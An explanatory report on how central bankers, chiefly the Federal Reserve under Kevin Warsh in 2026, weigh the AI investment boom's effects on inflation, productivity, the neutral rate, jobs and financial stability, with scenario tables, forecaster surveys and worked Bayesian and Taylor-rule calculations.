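PIMCO estimates that a smaller term premium explains about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases. If the same is true of the one-point fall it estimates in the forward rate, AI news led investors to lower their estimate of the future neutral rate by about half a point over three years. Using −0.5 points in the Taylor rule, instead of the 0.1 to 0.4 points from the Ramsey formula, cuts AI's total effect on the recommended rate from 0.75–1.3 points to 0.15–0.4. AI still raises the recommended rate, but almost entirely because of inflation that has already happened.

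## What central bankers have concluded

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates twice in 2026, in September and December, because inflation was not falling fast enough. Many of its officials think the AI boom has added to that inflation. They disagree about when AI will let the economy produce more, whether that would allow lower rates, and whether lower rates could help people who lose their jobs to AI.

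### This year's rate decisions

The Federal Open Market Committee, made up of the Fed's governors and the presidents of its regional banks, sets a range for the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. The committee cut the range three times in 2025 and then held it steady for the first half of 2026. The June vote to keep it unchanged was unanimous, according to Invezz (2026).

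| Meeting | Change | Range afterwards | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June (four meetings) | None | 3.5% to 3.75% | |
| July | None | 3.5% to 3.75% | Wait for news on supply chains, investment and geopolitics |
| September | +0.25 points | 3.75% to 4% | Inflation too high |
| 28 October | None | 3.75% to 4% | Wait for more information |
| 9 December | +0.25 points | 4% to 4.25% | Inflation still too high |

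In August Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in May, set out a test for raising rates. In his Jackson Hole speech, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) said the Fed must be confident that underlying inflation is moving towards 2% "clearly and at sufficient speed". PCE prices had risen 3.7% over the previous 12 months and at an annual rate of 4.1% over the previous six. Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh raises stakes for Fed's next meeting*, observed that the speech put more pressure on the committee to act in September.

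Warsh also tracks the share of the 199 consumer spending categories in which prices rose more than 3% in a year. The share was 54% in August and 52% in December, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. In December, about 40 more categories than usual had increases that large. Memory chips directly affect only a few categories, so more expensive AI hardware cannot explain inflation this broad, though strong demand, energy and tariffs could.

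In October the committee held rates, although Governor Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, pushed for a quarter-point rise, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, said the Fed had to stop price rises in some sectors from spreading across the economy. Two weeks later the October inflation figures led many officials to signal support for a rise in December, and the committee voted for it unanimously.

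In his December opening statement, Warsh said the committee had removed "a second dose of accommodation", meaning he thought rates had been low enough to stimulate the economy. With inflation at 3.8%, a federal funds rate of about 4.1% is only 0.3% in real terms. The Taylor rule, with a neutral rate of 1% and no output gap, would set the rate at 5.7%. Warsh does not trust such rules enough to follow them, because economists know too little about the economy and the factors that matter change over time.

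Federal Reserve officials' median forecast for the federal funds rate at the end of 2027 is 4.6%, which implies two more quarter-point rises. *Fed unanimously hikes rates to 4%-4.25% and signals two more next year* (Gioino, 2026) reports that eight of the 18 officials who gave a forecast expect three rises. Warsh does not submit a forecast. The median forecast for inflation is 3.7% in 2026 and 2.4% in 2027.

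If both forecasts are right, the real federal funds rate will rise from 0.3% to about 2.2%, with three-quarters of the increase coming from lower inflation and the rest from higher rates. If electronics, energy and tariffs keep inflation up for longer, policy will stay much looser than officials intend unless they raise rates by more.

The forecasts also suggest that officials are planning higher rates even though they expect productivity to keep growing well. The median forecasts for 2027 are GDP growth of 2.5% and unemployment of 4.2%, up from 4.1% this year. If growth of 2.5% leaves unemployment almost unchanged, the economy's capacity must be growing at about that rate. Warsh says the labour supply is barely growing, so most of the extra capacity has to come from higher output per worker. This reading is approximate because each median can come from a different official.

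The White House wanted the opposite. Gioino reports that an aide to President Trump emailed the governors four days before the December decision to demand a "giant" cut, and that Trump insists there is no inflation.

### Warsh and the case for lower rates

Warsh originally argued that AI would let spending grow faster without causing shortages, so an interest rate that would normally be too low would be safe. Before taking office as Fed chair, he compared AI with the internet boom and thought it could hold inflation down while interest rates kept falling, according to Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported the idea, but economists were divided.

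At his confirmation hearing in April, Warsh called the present "the most disruptive moment in modern economic history", according to InvestmentNews' *For Kevin Warsh, all-powerful AI equals ‘American Ingenuity’* (2026). On 1 July, at a European Central Bank conference in Sintra, Portugal, he described AI as a "paradigm shift" still in its "first or second inning", according to The Pulse of NH's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh says US likely ‘big winner’ in AI race* (2026). If AI is that early in a nine-inning game, most of its gains are still to come, which makes them a weak argument for low rates now.

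By August, Warsh was asking questions where he had earlier made predictions. In his Jackson Hole speech, he asked whether AI would cause a large and lasting rise in productivity, and when, whether it would replace workers or make them more useful, and whether the next models would need even more capital or help design cheaper ones. He also said that the Fed sees only economic activity and has to infer what the economy could supply, which his original argument requires it to estimate.

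Warsh treats token sales and prices as evidence on these questions. In his speech, he cited reports that the two leading labs were selling more than $100 billion of tokens a year, over 500% more than a year earlier. Those reports were probably based on run rates, since revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI in the second quarter was equivalent to $73 billion a year.

Warsh also asked whether customers will keep paying a premium for the best models while the price of older ones falls to the cost of running them. Fortune (2026) reported this as a possible clue to whether AI is delivering the productivity gains businesses expect. Token prices could also show who receives the gains. Most of the benefit goes to the businesses that buy tokens, and perhaps their customers, if prices fall to cost, but labs and chipmakers keep more of it if the best models stay expensive.

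On 28 October Warsh asked whether AI would make it "harder or easier" to achieve price stability over the next several years, according to Reuters' *Warsh to attend Fed jobs and productivity task force hearing* (2026). In November 2025 he was confident that AI would make it easier.

By 16 November 2026, Fed staff had begun using models to work out what AI might do to the economy. In a speech that day, Warsh described three possible outcomes, which he called illustrations rather than forecasts. The table follows the account of the speech in Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026), except for the last column, which applies the reasoning about the neutral rate and the output gap.

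| Outcome | Growth | Unemployment | Is there a case for lower rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises productivity, and workers and owners share the gains | Stays above its long-run average | Close to full employment | Only if inflation falls, because the neutral rate would probably rise |
| AI replaces many workers | Above its long-run average | Higher than at full employment | Only if lower rates can create jobs for those workers |
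| AI disappoints investors and share prices fall | Slows, then recovers without the productivity gains | Rises more noticeably | Yes |

Before taking office, Warsh expected AI's success to allow lower interest rates. Of these three outcomes, however, the case for cutting rates is clearest if AI disappoints.

Warsh acknowledged that productivity growth had been reasonably strong but said it "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside". *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Warsh spent more time on the downsides than in earlier speeches, including job losses and a stock market fall. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he also mentioned the danger that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI against critical infrastructure.

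He did not mention inflation, although several of his colleagues had said the previous week that data centres were pushing up the prices of chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. All three outcomes in the speech concern what happens after the building boom. None covers a period in which AI raises prices before it raises productivity, which the American economy appears to be in now.

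Warsh still makes the long-run claim. He said in the same speech that AI could "supercharge idea generation" and sustain growth well above its historical average. But he no longer argues that this justifies lower rates now. In December he described productivity growth as strong and announced a rate rise in the same statement.

### The boom as a reason for higher rates

In February 2026, when the debate was still about whether to cut rates again, Fed Governor Michael Barr said he did not expect the AI boom to be a reason for lowering the policy rate. Eleven days earlier, Vice Chair Philip Jefferson had argued that sustained faster productivity growth could, other things equal, raise the neutral rate, at least for a time. GMT8 Press' *Federal Reserve officials warn that AI-driven productivity gains could push up neutral* (2026) reports both speeches.

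Jefferson returned to the subject on 13 November, arguing that permanently faster productivity growth might "increase firms' desire to invest" and so their demand for funds. If the supply of savings does not change, that extra demand raises interest rates, and it could do so even if inflation falls. The Ramsey rule gives a similar result through households, which want to borrow against higher future incomes, but Jefferson's argument requires only that firms see profitable projects.

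Cook (2026), in *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel*, noted that spending on data centres and chips was soaring even though interest rates were high by the standards of the past 20 years. If rates that high were not holding back demand, the neutral rate might already be higher than before the pandemic.

Data centre investment hardly responds to interest rates, so a boom in it doesn't show that borrowing is cheap for everyone else. Warsh saw strains in housing and agriculture in August, though he would not call financial conditions restrictive overall. Strong AI investment can raise the neutral rate while house builders struggle.

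A rate rise is therefore an awkward tool against an AI boom, because it mostly affects other borrowers. Warsh said in December that the least creditworthy companies had been paying considerably more than safe borrowers for loans since September, while mortgage and consumer borrowing costs had risen a little. Rate rises could still slow AI investment through share prices or through weaker AI companies that depend on borrowing. Warsh said investors were already asking whether and when revenue would justify the scale of the spending.

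Cook also thought the higher neutral rate might not last. It could fall once the productivity gains arrive and the investment rush ends, or if more of the country's income goes to well-off people, who save more of it. Lane reached a similarly uncertain conclusion for the euro area.

Barr's practical advice has held up better than the theory about the neutral rate. The Fed raised rates twice in 2026 and did not cut them. But the committee's stated reason was inflation, to which energy and tariffs also contributed, so the increases are not evidence that AI has raised the neutral rate.

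### Waiting for evidence

Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, calls himself an optimist about AI but thinks the Fed should ignore that optimism when it sets rates. In a speech in May, he accepted that AI might permanently raise productivity growth but found the data inconclusive, whereas data centres, chips, electricity and rising share prices were already adding to demand.

Musalem's argument also depends on which mistake is easier to correct.

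| | Faster productivity growth arrives | It does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| The Fed resists inflation now | Inflation eases and the Fed can cut later | Inflation returns to target |
| The Fed tolerates inflation now | Inflation may still rise, because spending grows first | Inflation stays high and people may stop believing in the 2% target |

Resisting inflation reduces output somewhat in the first column, because rates are higher than they needed to be for a while. Musalem cited a 25% probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth in early 2026. At those odds, resisting inflation is the better choice unless wrongly resisting it does more than three times as much harm as wrongly tolerating it. If the probability rose to 50%, the Fed should tolerate inflation whenever wrongly resisting it would do more harm than wrongly tolerating it. This calculation still overstates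 the case for low rates, because lasting productivity growth can itself call for higher ones.

Musalem draws a warning from the 1970s, when Fed officials overestimated how fast the economy could grow and blamed inflation on oil prices and other causes outside their control. Inflation became entrenched, and ending it took very high interest rates and a severe recession. Officials today could repeat both errors by expecting too much from AI and blaming inflation on the war with Iran, tariffs and memory chips.

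The comparison has limits. In August Warsh described medium-term inflation expectations as stable, and in December he said that longer-term market measures were well anchored. But he also warned that expectations tend to look durable until they fail, and in May Musalem had seen them creeping up.

A stronger objection to waiting is that proof may come very late, because the productivity figures are noisy and firms may need years to reorganise around AI. If the Fed waits for certainty, it could keep rates too high for much of a genuine boom. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment*, suggests a middle course in which officials look for early signs in detailed data and in what businesses are doing. Musalem does this too. He notes that, according to his own economists' research, productivity has risen in occupations where AI use has spread, but he does not treat that as enough to change interest rates.

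Musalem's speech lists recent remarks on AI and productivity by eight other current or former Fed policymakers. Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, also devoted a conference address to the subject, *Monetary Policy and Productivity* (Paulson, 2026). No official has named the productivity figure that would justify a rate cut, and Musalem says only that he would change his view if it became clear that productivity was likely to ease inflation pressures.

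### Unemployment caused by AI

In her February remarks, Cook said AI might raise output while putting people out of work, and that the extra unemployment might not be slack, meaning spare capacity that stronger demand would put to use. That could put the Fed's two goals in conflict.

Cook concluded that when AI replaces workers who are not qualified for the jobs available, education and training would often suit the problem better than interest rates. Suppose AI replaces 500,000 insurance claims processors, and insurers produce as much as before. Hospitals and builders have vacancies, but the claims processors are not qualified for them. If the Fed cuts rates, more people buy houses and builders compete for the same electricians. Wages and prices rise in construction, while most of the claims processors are still looking for work.

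By a common rule of thumb, each extra point of unemployment goes with output about 2% below potential, and the Taylor rule lowers the interest rate by half of that gap. If unemployment rose from 4% to 5%, the rate under the rule would therefore be one percentage point lower. That would be a full point too low if the whole increase came from workers whose skills no longer matched the vacancies. If the Fed assumed such a mismatch when demand was weak, its rate would be a full point too high.

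Real cases would probably fall between these extremes. People who lose office jobs look for other work, and more applicants for each vacancy hold down pay. Some retrain, and stronger demand can then help them find jobs. AI-related unemployment could therefore lower inflation somewhat, even if low interest rates could not quickly eliminate that unemployment.

Warsh's second scenario describes the same situation but classifies it differently, with automation raising unemployment above the level consistent with full employment. Taken literally, this means the Fed would be missing its employment goal, which is normally a reason to cut rates. Cook argues that the unemployment rate consistent with stable inflation may itself rise. If it does, one official could vote for a cut and another could oppose it based on the same unemployment figure.

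Job vacancies could help settle such a dispute. If unemployment rises while vacancies stay high, workers probably don't suit the jobs available, but if vacancies fall as well, employers probably lack customers. The test isn't needed yet, because unemployment has fallen from 4.3% when Cook spoke to about 4%, and in December Warsh reported slightly more job openings and few layoffs. Cook's evidence was narrower, covering less demand for programmers and rising unemployment among recent graduates over the past few years. Despite her concern about jobs, she was one of the two officials who pushed for a rate rise in October.

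### The discussion at Sintra

Warsh discussed AI at Sintra with Christine Lagarde, Andrew Bailey and Tiff Macklem, who head the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada. Most policymakers there agreed that cutting rates in anticipation of productivity gains would be risky, according to The Next Web's *AI’s hopes and fears take over the world’s big central-bank gathering* (2026). Warsh said inflation was too high, although Fed officials had become more open to the idea that AI would eventually lower it.

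Lagarde acknowledged that Europe was behind in AI investment and in the companies making the main advances, and described Europe and the United States as "sort of hostage to each other".

Officials also worried about financial risk. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, warned that a collapse in AI investment could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 crisis did, according to The Next Web. Lagarde has argued that AI could cause financial crises. If AI investment collapsed, central banks would need to cut rates quickly, even if they had just been raising them to restrain the boom.

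By December, inflation had become the more pressing problem in several countries. Warsh said other major central banks seemed to be making judgements similar to the Fed's, and that he expected them to tighten policy at the same time.

### The task force on productivity and jobs

Warsh announced five task forces in June, and one of them covers productivity and jobs. Its remit is to assess the economic effects of AI and other widely useful technologies, and what they mean for the Fed's employment and inflation goals. Three outsiders lead it, with Fed staff in support, according to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026):

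- Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.
- Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic, whose research describes how hard-to-automate tasks slow down growth.
- Asha Sharma, an executive vice president of Microsoft and head of its Xbox business.

Senator Raphael Warnock pointed out in August, in his *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026), that all three have direct financial ties to the AI industry. Andreessen is also an old friend of Warsh. He called Trump's nomination of Warsh "a fantastically good choice", KEYT reports.

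Warsh told Congress in July that he wanted outside views but that the Fed would make its own decisions. "We're not outsourcing anything," he said, according to FedScoop. At Jackson Hole he added that the task forces' recommendations would not affect current rate decisions. That limits the immediate danger from conflicts of interest, but a longer-term danger remains because the task force could influence which data the Fed collects and how much productivity growth its models assume. People who profit from AI have an interest in high estimates of its benefits, and usually in lower interest rates as well.

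The task force held a conference at the San Francisco Fed on 16 November, where Warsh gave the speech about the three outcomes. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) lists 13 speakers besides Warsh and Daly, who chaired the panels. Eight came from companies or investment firms, including the heads of the payments businesses Stripe and Affirm and of a robotics maker. Four came from Stanford, MIT and the Brookings Institution, and the last was Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary. Sharma was not on the programme, and Jones attended but did not speak because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

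The main evidence comes from *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* (Brown, 2026), which reports that Max Levchin, head of Affirm, told Warsh that AI had made the company's engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of new features by 80%. These are the same claim, since doing five times as much for the same pay cuts the cost of each feature to a fifth. If software development were 2% of the economy's costs (an assumed figure) and every team matched Affirm's, the saving would be 1.6% of output. Spread over four years, that is 0.4 percentage points a year, a large effect by the standards of the current data. But Affirm is a technology company that chose to adopt AI heavily, so it is unlikely to be typical.

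Patrick Collison, head of Stripe, said twice as many new businesses were launching on its platform each week as a year earlier. That could be an early sign of faster growth, because new firms often try methods that older ones avoid. It could also reflect Stripe winning customers from competitors, or people starting tiny businesses that never earn much.

Erik Wexler, who runs the health system Providence, reported that AI transcription of appointments saves some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. This could be a large benefit that the productivity statistics miss. If doctors used to finish their notes at home, employers may never have recorded those hours, in which case neither measured hours nor measured output changes unless the doctors now see more patients.

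Andreessen argued that AI's economic effect will be smaller than both enthusiasts and pessimists expect. He divided the economy into fast-changing industries, such as technology and media, where innovation lowers prices, and slow-changing ones, such as health care, education and housing. He argued that regulation and weak competition keep the second group from changing quickly, which will limit both job losses and productivity gains. He said growth might not rise much at all.

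Andreessen's idea resembles William Baumol's explanation for the rising cost of concerts, except that Baumol blamed the nature of the work and Andreessen blames rules. The difference matters because governments can change rules. Andreessen invests in technology companies, so he also stands to gain if they do.

Slow sectors limit growth less than Andreessen suggests. Suppose they account for 40% of the economy's costs and never improve, while productivity doubles everywhere else. If people consume both kinds of output in fixed proportions, total output still rises by 43%, or about 1.8% a year over 20 years. That would roughly double the growth rate the economy would otherwise have had. The economy would stagnate only if the unregulated industries also improved slowly. Wexler's example also shows that AI can save time within health care under existing rules.

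But if Andreessen is right, the original argument for lower rates is much weaker. Small productivity gains could not hold down inflation while spending grew quickly. The data centre boom would still have raised demand, and investors would eventually learn they had expected too much, which is the third of Warsh's outcomes.

Much of the day's discussion was speculative, according to Reuters reporting summarised in EconoTimes' *Warsh Says AI Could Lift U.S. Growth but Warns of Economic Risks* (2026). The executives described their own companies, so their accounts cannot show how common their experience is. Surveys of thousands of firms find much smaller effects.

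Warsh spoke of "artificial intelligence" in August and "super intelligence", or SI, in November, because Trump had ordered federal agencies to use the new term. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The Fed now uses the term for AI in general, including the transcription software at Providence, so its use does not mean that officials think superhuman systems exist.

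All five task forces are due to make recommendations by the end of the year, though Warsh warned in October that some may be late. The committee has set aside one of its eight meetings in 2027 for long-term strategy, with no vote on interest rates expected. That meeting would be a natural place to discuss the productivity findings, but the Fed will set rates several times before then.

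## How much weight to give the possibility of much faster growth

Some economists think AI could raise growth well above anything in the modern American record, which would make today's estimates of potential output and the neutral rate badly wrong. Current data cannot rule this out, so even central bankers who see little effect of AI on productivity so far have to decide how much to prepare for it.

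### Four cases

In an ordinary investment boom, companies build data centres until they have enough, AI makes some work quicker, and growth settles at about 2% a year. In a lasting productivity gain like the one in the late 1990s, TFP grows about one percentage point a year faster for a decade, and GDP grows 3% a year or slightly more.

In a growth acceleration, AI takes over so much work that GDP grows at least 6% a year for many years. The 6% threshold is arbitrary, but it is well above the 4.06% average that *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports for the post-war boom from 1951 to 1973. In the last case, the AI boom ends in a recession, with share prices falling and some AI companies unable to refinance their debts.

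| | Ordinary boom | Lasting gain | Acceleration | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token sales | Growth slows within a few years | Grow for a decade, to a few percent of GDP | Keep multiplying as firms buy AI instead of hiring | Stall or fall |
| Token prices for a given quality | Keep falling | Keep falling | Fall more slowly, then stop falling | Fall faster as computing capacity sits idle |
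| TFP growth a year | 0.5% to 1% | 1.5% to 2% | Above 3% | Near zero for a time |
| Ten-year real yield | Falls from its current 2.9% | About 3% or higher | Much higher, unless the gains go mostly to people who save them | Falls, while risky firms pay more to borrow |
| Unemployment | About 4% | About 4% or lower | Could rise a lot if AI replaces workers quickly | Rises, with fewer vacancies |

A financial bust can happen alongside a lasting economic gain, as it did in the technology crash of 2000. The same could happen with AI if competition made models so cheap that customers gained a great deal but the companies that built the data centres could not pay their debts.

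### What forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey described three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. On average, the economists gave this level a 14% chance.

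| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | Economists | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All things considered, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| If AI progress is rapid, 2025–29 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| All things considered, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| If AI progress is rapid, 2045–49 | 3.5% | 4.0% | 5.3% |

So even if AI could do most human work by 2030, the typical economist would expect growth like that of the late 1990s. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, notes that the United States last grew faster than 3.5% a year over a decade in 1992–2001. Economists expected unemployment of 6% in the rapid case, below the rates that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

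The economists explained that firms took decades to get the full benefit of electricity and computers, that power stations and chip factories are slow to build, and that ageing populations and trade wars would offset part of the gain. The most optimistic fifth of respondents mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

Median forecasts don't show how likely extreme growth is. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual ranges, they found a 10% chance that growth in 2025–29 would exceed 4.6% a year, and a 10% chance that it would exceed 6.4% if AI progress was rapid. Multiplying the second figure by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives a 1.4% chance of both rapid progress and growth above 6.4%. The economists' probability of growth above 6% this decade is therefore probably between about 1% and 10%.

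Published estimates outside the survey differ far more. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace labour. They also cite a 2025 projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, an American forecasting group, that AI will raise GDP by only 1.5% by 2035.

Karger and colleagues found that the forecasters disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Impressive new models would therefore not settle how much weight a central bank should give to much faster growth, because two economists could agree on everything a model can do and still be several percentage points apart on growth.

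The survey has two weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts contacted finished it, and it took eight hours on average, so the respondents may be unusually interested in AI. It also closed in February 2026, before most of this year's growth in token sales.

### Updating on token sales

Bayes' rule shows how much those sales should change a forecast. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

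new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose an official initially puts the probability of an acceleration at 5%, or odds of 5 to 95. Suppose also that sales growth like today's is twice as likely if an acceleration is coming as if one isn't. The odds then double to 10 to 95, and the probability rises to 10 ÷ 105, or about 9.5%.

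The factor of two is a judgement. It would be right if such growth came before 90% of accelerations but also occurred 45% of the time without one. The second number has to be fairly high because sales of a successful new product often multiply from a small base, and an ordinary boom would produce the same few years of rapid growth as a lasting gain.

| Starting probability | If the evidence is 2 times as likely | 5 times | 10 times |
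|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 21% | 34% |
| 20% | 33% | 56% | 71% |

If the evidence doubles the odds of much faster growth, the starting probability matters more than the evidence. A sceptic who starts at 1% and an enthusiast who starts at 20% can both update correctly on the same sales figures and end up at 2% and 33%.

Officials can easily count the same evidence several times. An official who doubled the odds of much faster growth for token sales, again for data-centre investment and again for share prices would raise the probability from 5% to about 30%. But all three largely reflect companies' and investors' high expectations of AI, so once the official knows about the sales, the other two add little.

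Raising the probability of an acceleration from 5% to 9.5% would not change interest rates much either. If an acceleration means 10% growth for a decade, the Ramsey formula with ρ at 1% and γ at 1 gives an increase of about a quarter of a percentage point in the ten-year real interest rate, the size of one ordinary rate rise.

### Evidence that would tell more

TFP is the most direct measure of what AI adds, but it varies too much from year to year to distinguish an ordinary boom from a lasting gain quickly. Suppose trend TFP growth is 0.6% a year in an ordinary boom and 1.6% in a lasting gain, and growth in a single year typically differs from trend by 1.5 percentage points. Four years of 1.6% growth would then multiply the odds of a lasting gain by only 2.4. An official who began with a 25% probability of a lasting gain, the St. Louis Fed staff's estimate for early 2026, would raise it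 to 45%.

TFP works much better for spotting an acceleration that has already begun. On the same assumptions, one year of 4% TFP growth would be 13 times as likely with a 4% trend as with a 0.6% trend, and would raise the probability of the 4% trend from 9.5% to 58%. But TFP also grows fast after recessions, as firms put idle workers and machines back to use, so officials would have to rule out a recovery first.

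Rising real yields are ambiguous evidence that investors expect faster growth. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 suggests that AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates around the world by adding to the demand for capital. Yields could therefore rise in an ordinary boom, even if nobody expects faster growth. Unemployment of about 4% is consistent with every case except one in which the boom has already started to end badly.

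The level of token sales will become more informative than their growth. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annual sales equal about 0.3% of American GDP, though some of their customers are abroad. If sales tripled every year, they would reach 1% of GDP in 2027, 3% in 2028 and 9% in 2029. Business investment in information equipment and software totals about 4% of GDP. Firms could not spend 9% of GDP on AI unless it replaced many of their staff or let them produce much more, so each further tripling would be stronger evidence of such effects than the last.

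Korinek and McKelvey propose watching for token prices to stop falling because buyers compare the price of AI with wages, which would be better evidence of an acceleration. They warn that by then a central bank might have seen years of low growth and low inflation, with nothing in its data to prepare it for the change.

Token prices could also stop falling because computing had become more expensive. The quantity of tokens sold helps to distinguish this from AI replacing workers. Prices stay up in both cases, but growth in quantity slows if chips are scarce, whereas customers buy more and more if AI is replacing workers. Neither pattern is present now, since token prices fell sharply during 2026 even though chip rents rose.

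Knowing what share of AI research AI does itself would help distinguish a lasting gain from an acceleration. Karger and colleagues cite work by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who conclude that the gains from AI are likely to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. Labs could report how much computing they need each year to reach a fixed level of performance. If that amount fell faster and faster while the number of researchers stayed the same, AI would probably be speeding up its own development.

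### The 1970s and the 1990s

The Fed has made large judgements about productivity twice in the past 60 years, and got one of them wrong. In the 1970s, officials overestimated how much the economy could produce. The economist Athanasios Orphanides later collected the estimates officials had at the time and put them into the Taylor rule. The resulting interest rates were close to the low ones the Fed set, which suggests that officials were responding sensibly to inaccurate estimates.

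A small error in estimating the growth of potential output becomes a large one if it lasts. If officials think potential output grows 3.5% a year and it grows 2.5%, after four years they overestimate spare capacity by four points. The Taylor rule then gives an interest rate two points too low. Musalem adds that the Fed had lost so much credibility that interest rates stayed high long after inflation began to fall, so borrowers kept paying high real rates because of the mistake.

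In the late 1990s, Fed chair Alan Greenspan held off raising rates even though standard estimates showed the economy growing faster than its potential. He had asked the Fed's staff to break productivity down by industry. The official data showed productivity falling for years in service industries with healthy profits. That was hard to believe, so he concluded that the statistics were missing real gains. Later data showed that productivity growth had picked up.

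Greenspan's gamble was safer than the same decision would be now.

| | Late 1990s | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal funds rate | Above 5% | 4% to 4.25% |
| Inflation | Core CPI falling from about 3% towards 2% | PCE 3.8% and rising |
| Real policy rate | Above 3% | About 0.3% |

If Greenspan had been wrong about productivity, inflation would have risen from a low level, with policy already fairly tight. According to Musalem, the Fed cut rates in 1998 because financial crises in Asia and Russia had spread to an American hedge fund, not because of productivity, and it was raising rates again within a year as the economy overheated. Two Fed officials, Laurence Meyer and Al Broaddus, were already arguing that faster productivity growth called for higher real rates.

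Suppose, as a rough illustration, that resisting inflation unnecessarily costs 1% of a year's output, while tolerating it wrongly leaves inflation two points higher, and each point costs 2% of a year's output to remove. The second mistake then costs 4%, so tolerating inflation makes sense only if the probability of a large productivity gain is above 80%.

Fair Observer's *When AI Confuses the Central Banker* (2026), an opinion essay, makes the best argument for a lower threshold. Because of the productivity J-curve, some inflation during the transition may be temporary, and high interest rates could discourage the spending that would end it. If high rates delayed a gain of one percentage point a year by three months, output would be 0.25% lower in each of the next ten years, a total loss of 2.5% of a year's output. Resisting inflation unnecessarily would then cost 3.5%, and the threshold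 would fall to 53%.

That is still twice the St. Louis Fed's estimate. High rates probably delay AI by less than this, since borrowing costs are a small part of a data centre's budget. The essay itself accepts that tolerating inflation could feed speculation and excessive debt.

Much faster growth would probably raise the neutral rate by several percentage points, unless the gains went mostly to people who save them, so it strengthens the case for low rates less than it might seem to.

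### If the boom ends badly

The Bank of England is more worried about how companies are paying for AI than about whether the technology works. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. About half of the money, or around $500 billion a year, would come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. Companies had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by the start of October, according to *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026).

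The largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Once chipmakers and data-centre operators are included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government. The Bank of England expects the industry to need even more in 2027.

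Bonds are only part of what the hyperscalers owe. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that their debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees come to slightly more than $4 trillion, or about 12% of American GDP. This is the total they could have to pay. Lenders would lose most of it only if these very profitable companies failed, and shareholders would lose first. Smaller data-centre developers are more fragile, and investors already charge lower-rated AI borrowers more than before.

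The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". A chipmaker may invest in a data-centre company, sell it chips and promise to rent its computers. If AI sales then disappoint, the chipmaker loses a customer, the value of its shares in that customer and the use of the computers, all at once. A bank that lent to both companies might wrongly believe it had spread its risk.

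Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, described three ways the boom could go wrong: investors overvalue the returns, the profits come too late, or the public stops trusting AI (EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026)). The European Central Bank (ECB) adds a fourth, competition from cheaper AI models (The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026)). The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) finds that banks would not lose much directly if AI shares fell, but could lose through investment funds and other lenders they deal with.

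Swings in AI shares have done little damage so far. The Bank of England found that they had made markets more volatile without spreading far, and that British banks were resilient. It is more concerned that AI, energy prices and government debt could cause trouble at the same time. Heavily indebted governments would have less room to help, and a central bank would find it harder to cut rates with inflation near 4% than the Fed did in 1998, when inflation was low.

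### Setting rates without knowing the case

One approach is to use a rule that needs no estimate of potential output or the neutral rate. Orphanides and the economist John Williams studied rules of this kind in the early 2000s. A common version is

new rate = last quarter's rate + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + (unemployment a year ago − unemployment now)

The rule uses only the change in unemployment over the year, so an error in an official's estimate of its normal level affects both years equally and cancels out. With core inflation at 3.3% and unemployment unchanged over the year, the rule gives a rise in the interest rate of 0.65 points in a quarter. The Fed has raised the rate by 0.25 points in each of the last two quarters. Some officials suggested a half-point rise for December, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026).

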